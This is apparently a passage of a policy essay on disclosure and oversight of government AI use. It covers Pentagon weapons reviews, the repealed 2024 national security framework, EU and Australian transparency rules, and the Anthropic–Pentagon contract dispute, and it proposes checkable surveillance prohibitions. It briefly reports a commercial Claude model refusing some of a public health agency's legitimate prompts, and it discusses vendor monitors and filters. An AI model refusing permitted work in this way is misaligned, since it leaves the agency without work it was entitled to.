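Totals cannot show whether an exemption was mistaken, because correct and mistaken exemptions are counted the same way. The working group can advise whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a service or agency asks, so a service that is wrongly confident its weapon is exempt may never learn of the error. Finding the mistake would take an inspector with access to the classified design. Human Rights Watch has asked the Pentagon to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs a review, which would at least help an inspector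 know whose decisions to check.

The official's reason for silence in 2023 does not apply to totals, since a total doesn't describe any individual weapon. But a very small total can still reveal information. If the public knew of only one autonomous drone program and the yearly number of approvals rose from zero to one, observers would guess which weapon had been approved. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by reporting a running total for several years. Silence also reveals information, because a department that reported no reviews in 2019 and later stopped answering has given adversaries reason to suspect that the number has changed. Reporting on fixed dates, as with the public summary, would avoid this.

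The Pentagon has a good reason to keep its performance thresholds secret, since adversaries could plan around them. It has no comparable reason to withhold the number of refusals. The directive allows senior officials to reject a weapon, but the public has no evidence that they ever have. A year without refusals would not prove that the officials approve everything, because program managers may drop weak proposals before submitting them. Ten years without one, alongside dozens of approvals, would give Congress good grounds to ask whether they do. The same holds for the officials who approve relaxed behaviors in an AI model. Publishing their names would let citizens know whom to question, and publishing the number of requests they have refused would let citizens see whether the approval requirement limits anything.

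## Published lists of prohibited and high-impact government uses

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. For most other military and intelligence uses of AI, the United States had public rules for about nineteen months. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied NSM-25, a memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024. The framework listed some uses of AI that agencies had to avoid and others that they could adopt only with extra safeguards. President Trump revoked the memorandum and its guidance in June 2026.

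The framework covered AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes government computer systems for intelligence, military command and classified information. It applied to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and to the departments responsible for justice and immigration when they used such systems.

### What the 2024 lists contained

The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason. Agencies could not remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained staff responsible for the estimate.

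A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, for example to safety or civil liberties. The framework presumed that seven activities were high-impact, including labeling someone a suspected terrorist when the label could affect that person's liberty, job or right to enter the country. Another was running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight, in ways that could cause it to spread or damage infrastructure.

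Some activities appeared on both lists, and the difference lay in how much the agency left to the AI.

| Activity | Prohibited | High-impact, so allowed with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and asylum | AI makes the final decision on a person's status | AI significantly influences the decision |
| Intelligence reports | An agency circulates a report based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning | AI is the only means of producing a finished report |
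| Biometric data, such as face images | AI infers religion, ethnicity or politics from this data alone | AI identifies or tracks people in real time from this data alone, for military or police action |

An asylum seeker could learn from these entries that an official had to make the final decision but might rely heavily on a model. The lists did not show which agencies did this or what their models would refuse.

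Two of the nine prohibitions banned only conduct that was already unlawful, such as "unlawfully" disadvantaging someone because of race or religion. All nine depended on the agency's intent or purpose, so an agency whose software inferred people's religion as a by-product might not have broken the rule. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a Brennan Center report, calls the Biden administration's rules on AI risk "inadequate to begin with".

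Department heads could add categories to either list. They had to publish their additions in unclassified form, except for sensitive ones, which they could put in a classified annex. A public summary of a government configuration would divide its contents in the same way.

### Safeguards, waivers and inventories

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its purpose, benefits and risks in writing, and drop the plan if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. It had to test the system in a realistic setting, check whether it performed worse for some demographic groups, train the operators and give staff a way to report prohibited uses. Someone not directly involved in developing the system had to evaluate it, but only "to the extent practicable", and the evaluator could be another official of the same agency.

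The framework gave government employees more protection than anyone else. If AI informed an adverse decision about their job or their access to classified information, the agency had to tell them and, where practicable, give them a way to dispute it. The framework had no similar rule for travelers or visa applicants.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard, but not a prohibition, for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer first had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days.

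The Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and other department heads also had to publish the total number of waivers each year and how many were still active. The Pentagon publishes no totals for reviews of autonomous weapons. The waiver requirement suggests that, in 2024 at least, the White House thought agencies could release these totals without endangering operations.

Each year, agencies had to send the national security adviser an inventory of their high-impact AI uses, with the purpose and risks of each. The framework did not require a public version, so citizens could learn how many exceptions an agency had made but not what it was using AI for. According to Toh and Ayoub, the military keeps its AI inventories secret, although its unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects by 2023.

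### What replaced the framework

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, also rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework carried out a section of NSM-25 and so almost certainly lapsed too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) defends the change on the grounds that NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

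NSPM-11 replaces the two lists with one short set of limits. National security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and their use of AI must be consistent with the Constitution and privacy law. Like the 2024 ban on unlawful discrimination, the ban on unlawful surveillance is weak because it adds no limit where the law sets none. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the country.

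NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for a new policy on AI in national security systems, to be issued by the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies. The memorandum's secret annex was due the same day. It is unclear whether the two bodies met the deadline. The memorandum anticipates publishing a separate strategy on AI risk but does not mention publishing this policy. Every federal use of AI had fallen under either the framework or the civilian rules, which exclude national security systems. The framework's repeal therefore left those systems under neither until a new policy takes effect.

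A few limits do not depend on the framework. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement is weaker than the 2024 prohibition, but a president cannot revoke it by memorandum.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has tried to remove its suppliers' limits on how it uses AI. It began with the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, issued on 9 January. Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary from a company that sells technology to agencies, lists a requirement to put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military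 AI in Strategy Document*, the board can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a statute imposes it.

NSPM-11 applies similar pressure across the national security agencies. They must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, and must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Breaking Defense reads this as aimed at any company that tries to restrict government use, and at Anthropic in particular. An agency head can keep such a supplier for up to a year under a waiver, which Breaking Defense reports is available for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model the NSA uses. Agencies must report these waivers to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to publish a total.

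A contract that permits any lawful use leaves the law as the only limit on what the agency may do with the model. This is reassuring if the law is clear and public, but for years the government thought its bulk collection of call records under Section 215 was lawful, based on an interpretation that the public could not read. The model may still refuse a request that the contract permits, and the memorandum leaves open whether refusals that a company trained into its model count as preventing use.

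AI companies' voluntary commitments to the government also do not appear to restore the lists, because those commitments concern the companies' own controls and not what agencies do with the models.

### The civilian rules and their exemption

Civilian agencies still have a published standard, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025 but kept much of its approach. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. They also publish inventories of their AI uses.

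National security systems fall outside these rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to include a use in the inventory when they are unsure, but exempts AI that is part of a national security system or used "within the Intelligence Community". Read literally, the exemption covers even an intelligence agency's chatbot for holiday pay questions. OMB (2024) said it left out national security systems because its legal authority for the civilian rules did not extend to them, but agreed that someone had to manage their risks. That was a good reason as long as the framework covered those systems.

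The exemption depends on the computer system rather than the person affected. If an immigration office uses a model on an ordinary system to summarize visa applications, the use belongs in the public inventory. If the office moves the same work to a classified system, the agency can leave it out of the inventory, although nothing has changed for the applicants. NSPM-11 calls for the new national security policy to be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21. A requirement to publish at least the high-impact categories would do much to achieve that consistency.

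### Europe's closed register

The European Union's AI Act contains a public list of prohibited practices. It bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions, and AI that predicts solely from profiling whether someone will commit a crime. But the Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even by private contractors.

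Under the Act, suppliers of most high-risk systems and the public bodies that use them must register those systems in an EU database that the public can search. Entries for high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can read. These entries also omit the description of a system's input data and logic that suppliers of other systems must provide. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of its high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027.

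Under this design, citizens can see less about police and migration systems than they could under the 2024 American framework, because they get no list of added categories or count of exceptions. Regulators can see more, since they can view individual systems without asking the agency. The Commission must, however, publish yearly reports on police use of live facial recognition in public places, based on combined figures from member states and without sensitive operational details.

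The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to disclosing a spec. Developers that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must include the system prompt and describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The public may receive only a summary. The report covers the model the developer places on the European market, so a version built exclusively for an army would probably fall outside it. The AI Office would then have a record of the standard model's rules but not of how they were relaxed for the army.

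### How disclosure duties work in practice

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries using data up to September 2025 and found that fewer than one in five require their own agencies to disclose their AI systems. Of the 135 governments, 126 had made some commitment to responsible AI, but only 28 had set up independent oversight bodies. A legal requirement doesn't guarantee disclosure either, since the index found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases where a country had an active framework.

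Australia has imposed such a duty since 2024, requiring most national agencies to publish statements about their use of AI. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* began with 194 agencies, then excluded those in defense and national intelligence, which the policy exempts, and one that had disappeared in a reorganization. In November 2025 the researchers searched the websites of the remaining 173 agencies and found 101 statements. They could not find statements for the other 72 agencies, or about 42 percent.

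The researchers then sorted all 2,923 sentences in the statements by topic. Every statement discussed compliance with regulations, in about eight passages on average. About a quarter did not mention how AI affected the public, and three in five did not define AI. The median statement was 498 words long, about a ninth the length of a typical app's privacy policy, but required roughly the same college-level reading ability. The researchers also had GPT-5 score each statement on four plain-language criteria. The average score was 1.55 out of 4, and no statement passed the criterion for simple words. The researchers checked only ten of those scores by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain. Other government documents scored almost as badly.

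What agencies disclosed depended largely on the definition of AI. The Australian Taxation Office does not count rules-based analytics as AI. The researchers point out that an agency can use a model to learn a pattern from data, turn the pattern into a fixed rule, and leave the rule out of the statement, even though it keeps the model's errors. A government configuration has a similar loophole if an agency treats a filter or score that a model produced earlier as separate from the model.

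Agencies' clearest statements were about what they do not use AI for. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, wrote "We do not use AI to process claims". A welfare recipient can understand that, and a whistleblower could contradict it if it were false. The agency's promise that a human makes the final decision is harder to check, because such statements generally lack details of how staff review the AI's output or how often they overrule it.

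These findings are somewhat discouraging for a public summary, because even a standard form, used by ordinary agencies with little to hide, produced many general assurances. They also suggest that a form should require a short, definite answer on how each use affects people, and that someone should check which agencies have not published the form.

### Rules for officials and descriptions of software

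A list of prohibited and high-impact uses limits what officials may do with AI, while a public summary describes how a particular model will respond to their requests. The list has the advantage of applying to every model. If the invented Foreign Assessments Office replaced Larkfield Analyst with another company's product, the summary would immediately be out of date, but a ban on AI making the final decision in asylum cases would still apply. The list can also govern how the government uses a model's answer. A model scores an asylum application the same way whether an official considers the score carefully or the agency rejects everyone below a cutoff.

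Lists of uses work less well for general-purpose models, which have no fixed use. An analyst could show a model a recorded interview and ask whether the speaker seemed afraid. The 2024 framework would usually have prohibited this, but the software did not have to block the request, and the agency's inventory might have described the model only as a tool for summarizing documents. The Australian researchers noticed the same problem with Microsoft's Copilot, which many agencies reported as a productivity tool. Once Copilot was part of ordinary office software, the risk depended on everyday decisions by individual staff. A summary of a model's behavior would at least show whether it infers emotions when asked.

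Agencies could publish their list of uses together with the summary of restrictions relaxed in their models, and match the entries. If the summary showed that a model was allowed to infer emotions but the list prohibited that use, a legislator could ask why the agency had wanted a model that would do it. If the list permitted AI to help identify suspected terrorists but the summary showed no relaxed restriction for that task, the agency might be using a different model whose rules it had not disclosed.

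As with Directive 3000.09, the office that wrote either document could withdraw it. A single sentence in NSPM-11 ended the 2024 lists, the public count of waivers and the duty to publish new categories. Congress could put the categories and the yearly totals into a statute and leave the details to agencies. The rules could then still change with the technology, but removing them would be a public decision.

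## Writing prohibitions that can be checked

Even a limit that only Congress can remove is of little use if nobody can tell when an official has broken it. Whether anyone can tell depends on the wording, which the Pentagon and two AI companies disputed for months in 2026. The details are unusually public because one of the companies, Anthropic, sued.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

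The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that, by January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It also records that the policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. Readers could not have learned about the cyber permission from Anthropic's 2024 announcement, which had kept the ban on malicious cyber operations.

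In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Amodei, doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

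On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to keep hostile suppliers from sabotaging military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

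The Pentagon issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier does not become a supply-chain risk under the law by enforcing its restrictions openly and honestly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

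On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case.

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the two limits, but neither disputed that Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon followed them. Judge Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Even asking questions was risky, since the Pentagon justified the designation partly by pointing out that an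 Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection.

The limits were also vague. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026) notes that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. Even an auditor who could read every prompt would not know how many people an agency has to watch before its surveillance counts as "mass."

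### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its own contract for classified networks on 27 February. The next day it published three red lines and some of the contract's text. Unlike the red lines, the contract includes conditions.

| OpenAI's red line | What the February contract text bars | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Every case in which nothing requires human control |
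| No high-stakes automated decisions | Decisions that need a person's approval "under the same authorities" | Decisions that need no such approval |
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Monitoring under some constraint, however weak |

The contract begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", nearly the same words that Anthropic had refused. It adds that use must be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols" but does not name any.

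The contract's weapons ban depends on a requirement for human control, which may not exist. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment, which is different from human control, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that no policy triggers the ban. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it can change when the ban applies. The contract also cites the directive's testing requirements, but these already bound the Pentagon.

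For intelligence work, the contract requires compliance with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other existing authorities. This requirement may give OpenAI a contractual claim if the Pentagon breaks the law, but it doesn't forbid anything the law allows. The ban on unconstrained monitoring applies "as consistent with these authorities", which could mean either that the ban agrees with the law or that the Pentagon may do any monitoring the law permits.

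On 2 March, OpenAI announced two more sentences. One provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the part about bought data could be a real new limit. He says that under current law, intelligence agencies can analyze commercial databases about Americans without recourse.

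The word "intentionally" makes the ban depend on a purpose instead of a result. If an analyst searches a large database for foreign smugglers and the model also returns profiles of several hundred residents, the analyst has arguably complied, because nobody intended that result. Amodei warned about this same failure. Intent is also hard to prove, because a log records what an analyst typed but not why.

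"Consistent with applicable laws" can also be read in two ways. It may only describe the ban, which would then apply whatever the law allows, or it may limit the ban to unlawful surveillance, which would remove most of the ban's effect. The rest of the sentence favors the second reading, because the clause would be unworkable without an exception for lawful surveillance. Unlike OpenAI's red line, it omits the word "mass", so the ban would otherwise stop the Pentagon from using the model to watch even a suspected spy under a court order.

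Carson then argued the case as an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer might. FISA defines surveillance narrowly, as intercepting the contents of communications with a device, so analyzing purchased location records isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" imply watching over time, so they don't cover a single search for people in Tulsa who went to the mosque and booked a trip to New York. And the Pentagon promised only that it "understands" the limit in a certain way. Carson isn't sure anyone would apply the clause like this, but each step is plausible.

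OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither sentence includes this restriction, though it may matter more than either of them.

### OpenAI's defense and the replies

OpenAI presents the contract's wording as one of several protections. It runs the models in the cloud, controls their filters and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that nobody crosses the red lines. It also says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, and that it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

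The point about verification is the strongest, because a company that runs its own filters may see things that Anthropic could not. But surveillance is hard to detect with a filter. A request to sort a table of phone locations looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to residents, so the filter would need information about where the table came from. OpenAI also accepts in its later national security principles that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings.

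The cloud-only rule is meant to prevent autonomous weapons, which OpenAI says would need a model running on the device. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considers the restriction irrelevant because such weapons would use a model in the cloud anyway. A remote model could choose targets and send them to a drone. The rule does not restrict surveillance, since agencies can analyze data in the cloud.

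It is also unclear how much control OpenAI has over its filters. Mowshowitz reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the phrase "all lawful use" because they believed it would bar a company from building filters that refuse lawful requests. He doesn't vouch for that belief, and OpenAI says it keeps full discretion. The excerpts it published don't include a clause on filters. If the belief is correct, the filters can block only what the contract already forbids, so the contract's vague wording limits them too.

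OpenAI's claim about fixed laws is weaker. In the published text, only Directive 3000.09 has a full date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both many times. Mowshowitz writes that almost all the legal opinions he saw rejected OpenAI's claim, though he sees a case for it with the directive. But the directive's date appears in the sentence about testing, while the clause on human control refers to undated "Department policy". If the Pentagon rewrites the directive, as the White House ordered in June 2026, the testing standard might stay fixed while the ban on directing weapons changes.

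Termination is useful only if OpenAI learns of a breach and can prove it. Looser wording makes both harder, and a company that stops work over a breach it can't prove risks paying damages.

### The parts of a checkable prohibition

Suppose an auditor has the contract and full access to an agency's records, and has to decide whether the agency broke a prohibition. Each weak phrase in these contracts would leave the auditor with a question. Seven questions cover most of them:

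- **Actor:** Who must not do it? The Pentagon wanted its contractors and subcontractors to have the same access to Claude as its own staff, so a ban that names only the department could miss them.
- **Act:** What conduct does the rule forbid? "Surveillance" has one meaning in ordinary English and a narrower one in FISA.
- **Object:** Whom or what does the rule protect? A ban on surveillance of "Americans" may leave out foreign students or asylum seekers living in the country.
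- **Threshold:** How much is too much? "Mass" and "unconstrained" don't give a number.
- **Exceptions:** When may the agency do it anyway? According to Mowshowitz, the Pentagon wanted to promise that it would keep the ability to override an AI system "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers considered an escape hatch.
- **Interpreter:** Who decides doubtful cases? Under "all lawful purposes", it is in practice the Pentagon's own lawyers. A Pentagon official claimed that Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time for exceptions, which would have given the decision to the supplier.
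- **Evidence:** What record would show a breach? Anthropic had none that it could read.

Some prohibitions, such as a ban on letting AI launch a nuclear weapon, need no threshold because even one violation is unacceptable. But every prohibition needs records that show whether it was followed. Without them, even a perfectly defined rule depends on the honesty of those it limits.

### The two Standards in the 2026 framework

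A former Google DeepMind researcher designed *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* to withstand readers looking for loopholes. It contains two prohibitions, called Standards, and provides for an internal Review Body to interpret them.

Standard 1 forbids the use of a company's AI in systems that select and attack targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over "each specific engagement decision". It is much stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets a drone search an area for any tank of a certain model. Under Standard 1, an identifiable person would have to judge each attack. The rule also covers AI models that only help select targets, which the directive may not cover.

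The word "appropriate" appears here too, but the Standard defines it. The person must form an independent judgment about the target and the risk to noncombatants. A system fails if it produces recommendations too quickly for people to evaluate them, even if someone formally approves each one. For example, if five officers had to approve 600 targets in an hour, each would have 30 seconds per target. The Standard sets no minimum time and leaves the Review Body to weigh the time per decision, the number of recommendations per reviewer and other factors in each case. An auditor could measure all of these but might still disagree with the company about the result.

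Standard 2 forbids using bulk data to create profiles, risk scores or predictions about a person unless the agency has already identified that person as a subject of investigation, based on facts specific to them. For citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and for everyone on US soil, it also requires a judge's approval for each person. Its definitions close several of the gaps in OpenAI's text. Bulk data includes purchased data. Data counts as acquired once it enters a system that uses the company's AI, however the agency defines "collection". A list of identified people counts as individual profiling even if a statistical method produced it.

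Standard 2 is easier to check because a judge's order for a particular person either exists or doesn't. But it applies to data on a "substantial number" of people without giving a figure. It also exempts "overt, publicly acknowledged" analysis for non-intelligence purposes, so a welfare agency that announced its program could probably score every claimant for fraud. And it lets the military use AI to identify unknown people outside the United States in areas of active armed conflict, a term it does not define.

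Under the framework, any application covered by either Standard must run in the cloud, where the company can monitor and suspend the service. A company that receives only a demand for "all lawful use" would ask for the legal memos explaining why the planned uses are lawful. Both requirements would have given Anthropic evidence to check, though the Pentagon would probably have rejected them.

### Rewriting "no mass domestic surveillance"

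The rule below is an invented first draft that includes all seven parts.

> An agency, or a contractor working for it, may not use the model to produce information about an identifiable person from a collection of records on more than 1,000 people, however the agency obtained it. The rule protects everyone in the country, and citizens and permanent residents abroad. The only exception is for a person named in a judge's current order. The agency's inspector general decides doubtful cases and publishes every significant interpretation. The system logs each search, the collection it used and the order number. A result about a protected person without a valid order number is a breach.

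The table applies this draft, OpenAI's March text and Standard 2 to four cases.

| Case | OpenAI's March text | Standard 2 | First draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency searches purchased phone locations for residents who visited a mosque and then an airport | Seems to ban it, but on Carson's reading allows a single search | Bans it | Bans it if the records identify people |
| An agency intercepts a foreign target's messages, including some from his sister, a resident, and the model analyzes hers | Probably allows it, because nobody set out to watch her | Bans it without a judge's order for her | Depends on how the agency stores the messages |
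| A statistical filter lists residents whose travel resembles that of smugglers | Unclear | Bans it | Bans it |
| An agency searches the records of a resident named in a judge's order | Allows it only if "consistent with applicable laws" creates an exception | Allows it | Allows it |

Purchased location records often list phones by an identification number instead of a name, so an agency could argue under the draft that nobody in them is identifiable. The rule should therefore treat a phone, account or vehicle that the agency can link to one person as that person.

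The sister's messages raise a bigger problem. Her brother may have only 40 contacts, so an agency could copy his messages into a separate file and fall below the threshold of 1,000. The rule should therefore count everyone in the original collection. But then any summary of his messages that mentions her would break the rule, and the agency could hardly use the model on foreign targets with relatives in the country. A reasonable exception would let the model summarize a foreign target's messages if it replaces residents' names with a label such as "a resident". The agency would need an order to ask who the sister is or whom else she writes to. This is more permissive than Standard 2, but an agency is more likely to accept it.

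The statistical list shows why the rule has to cover results as well as intentions. Suppose 30 of 3 million travelers are smugglers, and a filter catches 90 percent of smugglers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will list 27 smugglers and about 30,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,100 people listed is a smuggler. The agency could say it never set out to watch the innocent people. Standard 2 adds a safeguard, because an AI result can't by itself justify a closer look at anyone.

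An agency could also get around the draft by asking the model to write the filter and then running it on another computer, because the model would never have produced information about anyone. The rule should therefore also forbid using the model to build tools for banned searches. Totals without names can stay legal, but only for groups of, say, 20 or more, because a total for one small village can identify a person.

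Searches of a named suspect are the easy case, but they show why the log is useful. An auditor could compare each order number in the log with the court's list and check the name and expiry date, without reading what the model wrote. A search of the suspect's wife under the same order would stand out. This works only if the agency can't edit the log.

The agency could publish the whole rule. The threshold of 1,000 limits the agency, and a smuggler couldn't learn from it how to avoid suspicion. A foreign agent living in the country would learn that the agency needs a judge's order, but the public laws on wiretapping already reveal something similar.

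### Whether precise rules invite loopholes

One objection to precise rules is that they show officials exactly how to avoid them. With a limit of 1,000 people, an agency can collect records on 999. A broad standard such as "no unreasonable surveillance" has no such threshold and can cover unforeseen techniques. The draft also shows how a precise rule can be too strict. If someone kidnaps a child, the police may need to check every phone that was near the scene, and no judge could name the kidnapper in advance. The rule would need another exception, perhaps one that lets a judge approve a search limited to a certain place and time, and each exception creates room for abuse.

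But vague words haven't prevented loopholes either. The government collected Americans' call records in bulk by stretching the meaning of "relevant". Carson's imaginary lawyer found gaps in OpenAI's text because the text didn't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring".

Whether a broad standard or a numerical limit works better depends mostly on who interprets the rule. An independent court can apply a broad standard sensibly and publish its reasons. When an agency interprets its own limits in secret, a broad standard allows whatever its lawyers will approve, and a number is harder to stretch. A rule can also combine the two. Standard 1 states its purpose, gives examples and directs the Review Body to resolve doubtful cases in favor of coverage. The surveillance rule could do the same, which would make it clear that splitting a database into pieces of 999 people defeats its purpose.

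### Whether vendors should set the limits

The Pentagon objected mainly to who wrote the limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. AFPI, the conservative think tank that favors publishing what AI systems refuse, filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He says those most accountable to the American people should define the terms of war.

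This is a strong argument. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and if the few companies with the best models all adopted the same limit, they would in effect be making military policy. If Anthropic did propose approving exceptions by telephone in the middle of an operation, that would come close to a veto.

It applies less well to a limit that a company states before the sale, because the buyer can read the limit and go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose among them. Amodei also accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions.

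The D.C. Circuit majority's concern about reliability is arguably a reason to write clearer limits. An unexpected refusal is dangerous in an operation, but officers can plan around a refusal they have read about in advance. According to the California order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. The cause was a mismatch between a general model and a specialized user, which a published list of relaxed categories could have shown beforehand.

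As long as the September ruling stands, however, suppliers have a reason to be vague. Anthropic stated two limits openly, refused to drop them and received a designation that it expected to reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company that words its limits vaguely avoids that risk, but the public learns less about what the model is allowed to do.

The objection about vendors concerns who writes the limits, so the best answer is for Congress to write them. The framework allows for this by letting its Standards lapse once Congress passes substantial legislation on the same uses. A statute would need the same seven parts, because "no mass domestic surveillance" would be as hard to enforce in a law as in a contract. Congress could also require the inspector general to report breaches to it, which no supplier can do.

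## Disclosing who may relax the rules

The strength of a prohibition depends on who can lift it, regardless of whether Congress, a company or an agency wrote it. If a rule forbids a model to profile residents but one official can lift the ban with a memo, the rule protects residents only as long as that official keeps it in place. A public summary should therefore list who can lift the prohibitions as a separate item, because readers cannot infer this from the prohibitions themselves.

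Knowing who decides is also useful when the decision stays secret. A citizen who will never see an approval can still ask a minister why an office grants so many, and hold the minister responsible for the answer. Forethought makes a related argument about coups. It expects that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, so it particularly values those that nobody can remove alone. It also wants AI companies' security to hold against their own senior executives.

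### Where the authority can sit

Several offices can relax a government configuration, and some can do it without asking the others.

| Office | What it can relax | Who can question it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's leadership | Training, filters and contract terms | Its board and staff |
| Agency head | The agency's own policy | Legislators, inspectors and the head of government |
| Program office | The system prompt and the list of users | The agency head |
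| Commander | How troops use the model in an operation | Superior officers and military lawyers |
| Legislature | The law | Voters and courts |
| Court | The limit in one case or program | A higher court |

American rules have differed widely in who may relax them. Anthropic's usage policy leaves government exceptions to the company's judgment, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review of autonomous weapons, and the 2024 framework let each agency's chief AI officer waive safeguards. A summary that names only who approves exceptions at the developer could miss a case where a program office relaxes the rules by editing a prompt.

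### The 2013 rules for drone strikes

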